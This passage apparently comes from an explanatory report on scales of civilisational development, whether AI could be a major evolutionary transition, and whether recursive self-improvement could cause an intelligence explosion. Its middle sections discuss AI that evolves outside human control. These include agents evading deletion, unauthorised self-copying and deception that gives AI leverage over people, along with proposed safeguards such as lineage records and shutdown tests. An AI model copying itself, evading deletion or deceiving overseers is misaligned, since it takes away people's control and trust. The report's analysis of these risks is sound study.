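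It is doubtful whether Chaisson's measure, power per unit of mass, captures even complexity. A hair dryer that draws 2,000 watts and weighs half a kilogram scores 4,000 watts per kilogram, more than an airliner. By Chaisson's account, the laptop could do about as much as an early supercomputer, yet it scores slightly less than the Cray-1, so decades of progress in computing have barely changed the score. For societies, he also counts only the mass of the people. Including the trillion or so tonnes of buildings, roads and machines would reduce the figure for world society from 50 watts per kilogram to about 0.02, below his range for plants.

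Chaisson uses these data to argue that a technological singularity, if one is under way, would be one of many. He compares it with the origin of language, of multicellular organisms and of life itself. He thinks people and machines are more likely to coexist than to fight for dominance. The comparison may be right, but the scale ranks jets above every computer, so it gives little information about how much smart machines will matter.

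### Morris's index of social development

The historian Ian Morris built an index of social development to find out when and why Western societies overtook Eastern ones. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) defines the term as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. He measures it back to 14,000 BCE with four traits: energy capture per person, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. For each trait, the highest level any society had reached by 2000 earns 250 points.

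The size of a region's largest city is the proxy for organisation. In 2000, Tokyo's 26.7 million people gave the East the maximum of 250 points, while New York's 16.7 million gave the West 156. The West scored 250 on each of the other three traits, for a total of 906.

This index is far more sensitive to information than Kardashev's scale. During the twentieth century, energy capture per person in the West doubled, while war-making capacity rose fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. War-making and information technology together were worth about 8 points in 1900 and 500 in 2000, so they account for most of the century's rise, although they are only two of the index's four traits. Morris weighted the traits equally because he saw no reason to prefer one, and he accepts that this may be wrong.

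AI would presumably raise the information score, but it isn't obvious how. Morris multiplies a score for how many people can read, write and count by the speed and reach of the media they use, and neither part covers a machine that does the reasoning itself. City size may also stop working as a measure of organisation if technology lets people work together from anywhere, an objection that an audience member raised when Morris presented the index in New York.

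In *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris (2013) projected twentieth-century rates of change forward and found that Eastern and Western scores would meet in 2103 at about 5,000 points. He called the projection linear and conservative. But all of history up to 2000 had added only 906 points, so repeating the twentieth century's gain would leave the total below 2,000 in 2103. Reaching 5,000 requires compound growth of about 1.7 per cent a year. It also implies cities of 140 million people, which Morris found hard to imagine functioning. The projection shows what would follow if the twentieth century's growth rate continued, and is not evidence that AI or anything else will sustain that rate.

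### Tegmark's stages and Bostrom's end point

The physicist Max Tegmark ranks life by how much of itself it can design. In *Life 3.0* (2017) he calls an organism's body its hardware and its knowledge and skills its software. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, gets both from evolution and can't learn much within a lifetime. People are Life 2.0 because they inherit their bodies but design much of their software by learning languages, trades and ideas. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well. Tegmark dates the first stage to about 4 billion years ago and the second to about 100,000 years ago, and thinks that AI might bring the third within a century. He suggests that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

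AI is central to this scheme, which resembles both Kurzweil's six epochs and the major transitions that biologists describe. An AI system that rewrote its own code and designed its own chips would meet much of the definition of Life 3.0. But Tegmark defines life as a process that can maintain its complexity and replicate, and the system would still depend on people to run the mines, factories and power stations that its hardware needs. Whether it had reached the third stage would depend on how much outside help the definition allows. The scheme is also very coarse, since farming, writing and the industrial revolution all fall within Life 2.0.

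The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an end point, technological maturity, instead of a series of steps. A civilisation reaches it when its capabilities bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He expects that superintelligent machines could get there much sooner than human researchers. His reason for thinking that anyone would get there is his technological completion conjecture, that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, someone will eventually obtain every important basic capability that a possible technology could provide.

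Nobody knows where the maximum lies, so nobody can say how far along humanity or its AI systems are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the present period a technological adolescence, and this image has the same problem. Bostrom does at least separate capability from success. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he considers futures in which humanity dies out before maturity, stagnates permanently below it, reaches it in a badly flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins itself.

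### Energy, information and self-design can move separately

These capacities don't all rise together, so a single ladder doesn't make sense. Plants, algae and bacteria capture roughly 100 TW through photosynthesis, about five times as much as humanity uses. That would give them a K of 0.8, higher than humanity's, even though they belong to Life 1.0.

The reverse is possible too. Ćirković discusses a scenario from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* in which people upload their minds into tiny, very efficient computers. They could carry out enormous engineering projects but see no reason to, and they use so little energy that astronomers elsewhere would never notice them. Tegmark would place this civilisation in his highest stage, but it might rank below present-day humanity on Kardashev's scale. A future built on AI could look like this if efficiency rose faster than demand.

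Experts can also disagree about where a single scale places humanity. The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from everyday objects through genes, molecules and atoms down to elementary particles. Ćirković puts humanity at about the level of genes, with some progress towards molecules. Gurses puts it at elementary particles, because laboratories can set the spin of a single electron. They disagree about whether a laboratory demonstration is enough, and the same question would arise for any scale that ranked societies by what their AI systems can do.

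A scale of ascending stages has no stage for collapse, but a numerical index can record a decline, and scores on Morris's index have dropped several times. Morris found the same five forces in every great collapse: mass migration, epidemic disease, state failure, famine after long-distance trade broke down, and climate change. He thinks another collapse is possible this century and would be worse than earlier ones because of nuclear weapons.

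Even a falling score doesn't show whether a civilisation is collapsing or choosing to use less energy. Halving the world's energy use would lower K by 0.03, whether the cause was nuclear war or better insulation and engines. Britain now uses at least a quarter less energy than in the early 2000s, partly because it imports more of its manufactured goods, and few people would call this a retreat from civilisation.

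The futurist Zoltán Galántai proposed ranking civilisations by robustness instead. His five levels run from a society that a local disaster could destroy to one that no threat could end. Ćirković objects that astronomers could hardly detect robustness from a distance, and that the higher levels require spreading through space anyway. The first objection matters little for placing AI in history. On Galántai's scale, AI would move humanity up if it made civilisation harder to destroy and down if it helped people make new weapons, regardless of how much energy it used.

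### The anthropologists' case against single-line stages

Nineteenth-century stage theorists such as Lewis Henry Morgan treated living societies as examples of earlier stages of development. They found similar customs among distant peoples and concluded that every society develops in the same order. In *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology* (1896), the anthropologist Franz Boas argued that the same custom can have different origins. Some peoples wore masks to deceive spirits and others to commemorate the dead, so the presence of masks in two places does not show that their histories were alike.

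Morgan's alphabet test led him to rank the Incas as barbarians, although they governed perhaps ten million people without writing, keeping their records on knotted cords.

Julian Steward, an American anthropologist of a later generation, still looked for regularities in history, but limited ones. In *Theory of Culture Change* (1955) he called his approach multilinear evolution. He compared early civilisations in dry regions of Mesopotamia, Egypt, China, Peru and Mexico, and found that they had developed in similar sequences under similar conditions. He did not expect hunters or herders elsewhere to follow the same path. His contemporary Leslie White held that culture advances as people harness more energy per head or use it more efficiently. Steward objected that such a general law could not explain why any particular society had developed as it did.

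Someone applying Steward's approach to AI would not assume that every country is about to enter the same "AI stage". A country that makes advanced chips, one that rents AI services from abroad and one with an unreliable electricity supply might change in quite different ways. His method also needs several independent cases to compare, but Earth is the only planetary case available, and it has not reached Type I. Ćirković considers it clear that the Milky Way contains no Type III civilisation, and reports that a large survey of other galaxies found none either. Astronomers have no example of a civilisation that has advanced further than humanity, perhaps because civilisations are rare.

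Between the 1950s and the 1970s, other anthropologists built numerical indices of cultural complexity. Morris notes that they agreed on scores 87 to 94 per cent of the time, and accepts that much of the severe criticism they later received was justified. The agreement shows that different researchers could apply the same rules, but not that societies develop along the same line. Some critics say that such scores dehumanise people. Morris answers that his question about the West is comparative and quantitative by nature, and that a high score doesn't make people worthier or happier.

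### Ranking without a required climb

The anthropologists' objection applies to theories about the order in which societies must develop, and a scale doesn't have to include such a theory. The Beaufort scale, for example, ranks winds from calm to hurricane without implying that every breeze will become a hurricane. Ćirković similarly defends Kardashev's types as a rough classification that researchers need before they can explain anything. He recalls the remark that Darwin would have been impossible without Linnaeus, who classified species without believing that they evolved.

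This is a good defence, but it means the scale can't be used as a forecast. Humanity's rating of 0.73 describes its energy use. The claim that AI will take humanity to Type I needs separate evidence about future demand for energy, and the IEA's estimates for 2035 point to a very small change. Ćirković himself goes beyond classification when he expects humanity to reach Type I soon, in astronomical terms, because energy use has grown exponentially for two centuries.

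Sharma uses the scale more narrowly. The calculation shows that the total supply of energy does not limit machine computation today, because so little of it goes to computing. Whether energy or hardware efficiency becomes the limit over the next decade depends on engineering choices that companies have yet to make. Sharma adds that the scale can't show who will have access to this computing power, which may be the most important question.

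## Could AI be a new major transition in evolution?

Whether AI amounts to a major evolutionary transition, like the origin of multicellular organisms, depends on how it reproduces, not on how much power or computing it uses. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could merge into a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once did. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI systems could evolve outside human control and displace people. Neither has happened. People can still have children without AI, and they still decide which AI systems to keep and copy.

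### New individuals and new kinds of inheritance

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions in 1995 with a list of eight. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined these mainly as changes in the way life stores and transmits information. They added that after a transition, things that used to replicate on their own can replicate only as parts of a larger unit. This creates a new kind of individual, but only five of the eight transitions clearly involve one.

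| Before | After | New kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules | Molecules enclosed together in protocells | Yes |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as the genetic material | DNA as the genetic material | No |
| Bacteria and archaea | Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus | Yes |
| Asexual reproduction | Sexual reproduction | No |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
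| Solitary animals | Colonies such as beehives | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

Many biologists now count only new kinds of individuals as major transitions, because no single theory underlies the full list. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* notes that this excludes sex and language. Szathmáry's revised list of seven transitions, which appears in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (Koonin, 2016), still includes language. He also co-authored *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which treats new individuals and new inheritance systems as two processes that often coincide but need not.

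The precedent that applies to AI depends on the criterion used. If AI matters as a new way of passing on information, the closest precedent is language, which changed human societies without fusing their members into one organism. If people and AI merged, the precedent would be the eukaryotic cell, in which both partners lost their independence.

### How two microbes became one cell

All animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells, which typically have about 1,000 times the volume of a bacterium. The lineage goes back at least 1.6 billion years. It most likely began as a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a microbe from a separate branch of life. Biologists disagree about the details of the merger, but the reasons for it are fairly clear.

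At first each partner could live and divide on its own. A bacterium that harmed its neighbour could survive the neighbour's death, so natural selection acted on the two separately. Then the bacterium ended up inside its neighbour, which had either engulfed it or been invaded by it. When the host divided, its daughter cells received some of the bacteria, a process biologists call vertical transmission. From then on, a bacterium that multiplied so fast that it killed its host usually died too, and pairs that worked well together left more descendants.

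Bacteria within the same host cell still competed, because those that divided faster could outnumber their slower relatives. Selection on whole cells therefore favoured arrangements that limited this competition. In most animals today, for example, only the mother passes on mitochondria, the energy-producing descendants of the captured bacterium. If both parents did, their mitochondria could compete within the offspring and harmful mutations could spread.

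The bacterium also lost most of its genes, while the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus that controls the cell. A mitochondrion can no longer live alone, and the whole cell now reproduces and competes as a unit. No organism has perfect control over its parts. In cancer, for example, cells resume multiplying independently and harm the body.

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* is partway through a similar merger. Its ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria between 90 and 140 million years ago. Some of the bacterial genes have moved to the amoeba's nucleus, and the amoeba sends the proteins they encode to the bacteria. Some biologists think the bacteria are still becoming organelles.

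For a transition to be complete, the parts must replicate only together, and selection must act on the whole. Close cooperation alone is not enough. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) gives the example of microbial biofilms, whose members regularly separate and form new groups, so the group has no descendants even though its cells do. A mule has the opposite limitation, since its body is fully integrated but it has no offspring.

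### Could people and AI reproduce together?

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks it very unlikely that human societies will evolve into something like beehives, but considers a merger between people and AI feasible. For selection to act on human–AI pairs, the pairs would have to vary, their differences would have to affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring pairs would have to resemble their parents. People already have these properties, and Rainey proposes that rules imposed from outside could supply them for AI devices, which lack them. He calls this process ecological scaffolding.

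He illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria that glow red or green. The experimenters put equal numbers of both in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 of these communities and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, the mixture survived, even though green cells still grew faster.

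Only the experimenters held these partnerships together, but Rainey expects that the bacteria would in time evolve to do it themselves. For example, if only one in ten offspring communities has the right mixture, a mutation that makes red cells interact with green ones might raise this to one in two. Since each surviving community leaves two offspring, the expected number with the right mixture would rise from 0.2 to 1. Communities with the mutation would soon replace the rest, and mathematical models suggest that such partnerships can last even after the outside selection stops.

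For people, the scaffold could be a law that everyone must have an AI device and that parents must copy its contents to a device for each child. Each child would then inherit the parents' genes and a version of the AI that had adapted to them. Families already do a little of this when they hand down phones, apps and subscriptions. Rainey accepts that hammers also evolved alongside people and affected their survival, but points out that a hammer can't learn from its user and respond in real time.

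Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", which may be true of the law but not of the evolution supposed to follow. At 25 to 30 years per human generation, 35 rounds of selection would take about a thousand years. Companies also update their AI models for millions of customers at once, which would tend to erase inherited differences between families. Any remaining differences would have to push the number of children people have in the same direction for many generations.

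Rainey and Hochberg (2025) dropped the requirement that the AI be able to replicate. The opening of their article, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a globally embedded AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Such a system could change its own code as conditions changed, and societies that used it well might outcompete others. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) includes AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education among the early signs of such a transition. If humans and AI merged into a single evolutionary individual, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI coordinated information.

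These examples show that people depend on AI and that it may affect who has children with whom, but not that people and AI reproduce as a unit. A road network also affects where people live and whom they meet, without becoming part of a new organism.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to make the more radical argument that a population can evolve by natural selection even if none of its members reproduce, through differences in how they interact with their environment. If that is right, a long-lived AI system could undergo selection without having offspring. It still would not qualify as a new individual by the 1995 definition, which requires that formerly independent things replicate only as part of a whole.

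### When a tool becomes part of an individual

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the new component itself. People built AI, whereas the ancestor of the mitochondrion was an independent organism. Rainey argues that this difference could make a transition involving AI hard to notice. Because AI first appears as a tool or product, people may still think of it that way after it has become part of how they reproduce.

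Something an organism produces can start its own lineage. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as ordinary body cells, escaped the body's controls, and now pass from animal to animal, evolving as separate populations. Most things that organisms produce never do this. Beavers' dams and human languages, for example, have changed the evolution of their makers without becoming new individuals.

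Rainey describes three possible routes for AI. It could persist without replicating and change the conditions in which people evolve, it could form its own lineages that later enter partnerships with people, or parents could pass it on to their children, as in his 2023 proposal. He puts today's large language models on the first route and describes them as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models do not produce offspring independently. He also says this route does not by itself create a new individual, which concedes the main weakness in the 2025 proposal.

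His example of businesses may be more realistic than the one about families. Firms vary and compete, but they don't usually have offspring. A firm that stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in a portable AI system could copy that system to a new site and recruit staff around it. The copy would resemble its parent, and competition could favour firms whose AI founded the most successful copies. Firms could reproduce this way much faster than humans do. But franchise chains already do something similar with manuals and training, and their employees still have lives and children outside the business. Firms would start to look like a new kind of individual only if AI ran the copying itself and changes passed from one branch to the next.

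Rainey warns that the partner that starts a merger doesn't necessarily end up in charge. If selection ever acted on people and AI together, people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried, noting that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, stability for the whole can come at the expense of its parts. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is explaining how to recognise such a transition, not predicting one. A human–AI individual also wouldn't necessarily have a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a separate question.

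### AI that evolves by itself

In an April 2026 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI that has its own descendants. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They suggest that it could become "Life 2.0", a label Tegmark had already given to human beings. The Living Library reprints the abstract under the title *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*.

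The danger depends mainly on who controls how AI systems reproduce. In a breeder scenario, people set the goals and choose which systems to copy. Programmers have used this method since the 1960s in genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal, and systems that make more copies of themselves become more common, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

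Digital experiments give some idea of what happens without a breeder. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, followed by parasites of those parasites. Cheating can arise in even simpler systems. Koonin describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly transferred the genetic material of a virus between test tubes that contained the enzyme needed to copy it. The molecules became very good at being copied, but they eventually lost all their protein-coding genes and kept little more than the signals that the enzyme recognises.

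These experiments are good evidence that uncontrolled replication favours selfish replicators, but weaker evidence about danger to people, since the programs in Tierra never left their closed environment. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that a replicator need not be intelligent to cause harm, citing the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of much cleverer animals. It therefore predicts that evolvable AI will become risky well before it matches human intelligence.

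AI could also evolve faster than organisms do. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent developed at work, but a copy of an AI system can inherit everything the original has learned. An AI system could redesign its successor without waiting for a useful random mutation. In an article republished by Stuff, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this with the way bacteria acquire ready-made genes from one another. A language model might identify a function it needs to survive, then find code that provides it.

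Attempts to remove such systems could make them harder to remove, much as antibiotics can make bacterial populations resistant. Suppose that a million copies are running, that 100 of them can evade deletion, and that a clean-up deletes 99.9 per cent of the others. About 1,000 ordinary copies remain, so the evaders' share rises from 0.01 per cent to 9 per cent. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions, a second clean-up raises that share to 99 per cent.

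The paper concludes that people must keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI. It argues that anything less would select for AI that escapes human control. But people can't have this control over models that anyone can already download, so the recommendation could fully apply only to future systems.

Szathmáry warns of a transition in which AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". Earlier transitions don't support the idea that replacement is normal. Koonin points out that simpler forms of life usually continue to exist alongside more complex ones, and bacteria still far outnumber animals. Replacement would also be competition between two separate lineages rather than the creation of a new individual out of people and AI. It would count as a major transition mainly because the winning lineage stored and passed on information differently.

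### Is AI domesticated or feral?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave a similar warning, arguing that competition between companies would make AI evolve selfish traits. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disputed this in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They replied that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild. In their view, AI development looks more like domestication, because companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems. They agree that AI reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous.

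Boudry applied this argument to Müller and colleagues in a July 2026 letter to PNAS. He had already made the case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and, at greater length, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a useful test of the disagreement. It keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to produce modified versions and tests them. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring, and he is right that this is breeding, however inventive the offspring are.

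Many people now modify AI models that anyone can download, and some select for attention-grabbing or harmful behaviour. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval farmers and dog owners also bred for many different traits without central control, and that when criminals breed an AI for attacks, the harm comes from their intentions.

That reply works when someone chooses the trait, but it is weaker when an automated service keeps whichever agents hold users' attention longest. Manipulative agents could then spread even if nobody wanted manipulation. The owner could still stop copying them after noticing the problem, so the process would fall somewhere between evolution in the wild and dog breeding.

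The two sides also disagree about whether breeding for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for mental ability. Boudry answers that chess computers became vastly better than people at chess without becoming any harder to control. Neither comparison fits very well. Farmers also selected for tameness, so a breeder can improve control along with other traits. Chess computers can only play chess, but AI developers select for programming skill, which is useful for copying software and breaking into computers.

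Boudry thinks that talk of deceptive AI is premature, because language models trained on human writing will naturally produce deceptive text in stories that call for it. Developers also train against such behaviour when they notice it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that the origin of the deception doesn't matter, because it gives AI leverage over people either way. This is a reasonable point about safety, but to show that deception was evolving, researchers would need evidence that deceptive systems left more copies and passed the trait on.

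Even careful breeding can fail, according to the reply. Developers have to judge a complex system largely by its behaviour, and tests can easily miss rare failures. If a system causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Boudry's domestication argument does not resolve this problem, because breeders can only select against faults they detect.

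Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves to other computers without authorisation. They say this ability could lead to an ecosystem scenario, but do not claim that it evolved. For evolution to occur, the copies must also persist, vary and pass on the variations that help them spread.

Boudry expects feral AI to lead to an arms race rather than a takeover. Computer viruses have spread for decades, some of them changing their own code, and defenders have so far kept up. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that humans are an exception, having wiped out several species of large animals, but expects feral AI to face competition from well-behaved AI. The comparison with computer viruses is only moderately reassuring, because people wrote those viruses, whereas an evolving AI might invent its own methods of attack. A reader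 of Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs keep many traits of their tame ancestors, so escaped AI might remain fairly docile. That comparison is weaker if an AI can rewrite its own code, since dogs can't edit their own genes.

By July 2026 the two sides mostly disagreed about timing. Boudry wants to prevent the conditions for feral AI and thinks self-replicating agents should probably be illegal, but says present methods are not bringing them close. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious damage. They go further than the passage they quote by saying the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome any expert considers possible. The Rio wording would support low-cost restrictions on self-copying now, even while the timing of the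 danger is disputed.

### When could a system become a lineage?

Applying such restrictions requires a way to tell an ordinary AI system from an evolving one. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking for five properties.

| Property | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system can start new copies of itself |
| Inheritance | Memories, code or other changes persist in later versions |
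| Variation | The system can rewrite, retrain or merge its parts |
| Selection | Rewards, users, markets or evasion affect which versions survive |
| Access | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside resources |

They would also make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records, which show where each version came from and what changed. Developers would have to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and test that the agents can be shut down.

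Checking for these five properties is more useful than asking only how intelligent a system is, because even a simple program can have all five, including replication, which a highly intelligent system may lack. However, the proposed thresholds are bans and required safeguards, with no numerical limits. Rana and Singh do not say how much variation or inheritance is too much, or how to combine the five properties into one assessment. This matters for their example of an agent that improves its own prompts and memory during a continuous run. The agent has a kind of inheritance, since its later behaviour builds on earlier changes, but it is a single agent and not a population.

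### Does today's AI meet either criterion?

AI partly qualifies as a new way of passing on information. Developers need only minutes to copy everything a model has learned, while every person has to learn to read from scratch. Developers can also combine parts of different models. But the 1995 list doesn't include writing or printing, which also changed how people pass on knowledge. People still choose which models to train, keep and copy, so for now AI looks more like a powerful addition to human culture than a separate system of inheritance.

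AI does not meet the criterion for a new individual, because people and AI systems can each reproduce without the other. A company can start a thousand copies of a model without anyone having a child, and people would still have children if every AI system stopped working. Even if people depended heavily on AI, the two would not form a new individual unless they also reproduced together.

Lineage records could show whether AI had begun to evolve outside human control. Breeders use the equation R = h²S, where S is how much the selected parents differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose that agents average 10 on a test of evading deletion, and that those which leave copies average 14. If h² is a half, the next generation will average 12. With exact copying, h² is close to 1 and the average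 will be nearly 14. A breeder who wanted evasive agents could produce the same change, so it would be evidence of natural selection only if nobody was choosing which agents to copy. Investigators would have to find a population that had lasted for many generations on computers without permission, with inherited differences that helped some variants spread, rather than one escaped system or a thousand identical copies of it.

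Evidence of a merger between people and AI would have to show that children inherit particular AI systems from their parents, and that differences between those systems affect how many descendants each family has. Businesses could provide an earlier sign if AI-run branches founded further branches, passed on their own changes, and grew or failed because of those changes. Even then, employees would not be parts of a new individual as long as they could leave and raise children without the business.

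## Can AI speed up its own development enough to cause a sharp break?

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so each generation can help companies build the next one sooner. Whether this loop leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves, and on whether more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. By November 2026 there was good evidence that the loop was helping one leading company improve its models about twice as fast as before. A loop too weak to keep accelerating by itself could also produce that speedup, and the data contain no evidence of a date when AI progress becomes infinite.

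### The argument from Good to Chalmers

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The premises establish only that the machine is a better designer than any human, not how much its successors will improve on it or how long they will take to build. If the first successor is 10 per cent better, the next is 5 per cent better than that, and the gains keep halving, even an endless series of generations would produce a total improvement of only about 21 per cent.

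The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for human-level machines, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers used "soon" to mean something like decades, so the argument could succeed without any sudden break.

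The step from AI+ to AI++ is the hardest to defend. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could then build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and 50 such steps would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. He considered the objection that returns might diminish, but thought a 10 per cent gain would more likely lead to a larger one. He argued that Alan Turing's intelligence differed only modestly from an average person's, yet this was enough to let him design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. The example shows that ability matters a great deal at a given moment, but not that the same extra ability will produce as much progress later, when researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

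### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the singularity hypothesis is a strong claim that needs much better evidence. Under this hypothesis, machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find, and he points out that one slow step can hold back a whole process. Hardware also faces physical limits and rising costs. He also notes that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and Go.

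The observation about chess and Go depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means an expected score about ten times the opponent's. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The choice of scale doesn't change the strength of the feedback loop, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if rescaling a measure of capability makes capability seem to respond more strongly to better software, it also makes research seem to respond less strongly to capability, and the two effects cancel.

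The other objections are stronger, but how much they matter depends on the numbers. Progress can become harder and still accelerate if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and a bottleneck may slow research slightly or stop it. Thorstad is right that neither Good nor Chalmers supplied those numbers.

### When better software keeps speeding up research

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard. If S doubles, the same system takes half as much computing. Let R be research effort. Then

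S′ = R^λ · S^(1−β),

so the growth rate of S is R^λ · S^(−β). The number λ shows how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The number β shows how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If β is positive and research effort stays constant, growth slows down.

If AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β). It rises only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

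The table shows how long a given number of doublings takes when β is 1, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

| Doublings of software efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 | never | never |

At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 each takes 15 per cent longer. A common estimate is that software efficiency triples every year, or doubles every seven and a half months. If the first doubling after automation took that long, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years at r = 1.2.

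This is the same kind of finite-time singularity as the one in the equations for world output, and real software can't reach it. Every useful task takes some minimum amount of computing, so efficiency has a ceiling, though nobody knows how far away it is. Progress accelerates while r stays above 1, but r must fall as software approaches that ceiling.

Although r determines whether growth accelerates, the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ is 0.24 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 2.7 per cent less time than the one before. The whole series then takes 37 times as long as the first doubling.

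An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but it still allows a sharp break in the form of a few years of very fast change. Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 1, and automation suddenly raises research effort tenfold. Software progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast. It then slows with each doubling of software efficiency, but returns to its old pace only after software has become ten thousand times more efficient. That improvement takes just under four years in this example, compared with more than eight at today's estimated pace.

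### Estimates of the returns to research

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provided the best-known evidence on diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad cites this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. But transistor density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold. For the American economy as a whole, the same study's figures imply an r of about a third. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether a loop would accelerate.

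Neither figure applies directly to AI software. To estimate r for AI, Cunningham and colleagues divide the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for software efficiency by the logarithm of the one for research effort. They assume that effort has tripled each year, because AI companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of software progress vary more. The table combines the estimates they cite with their figure for effort.

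| Estimate of software progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
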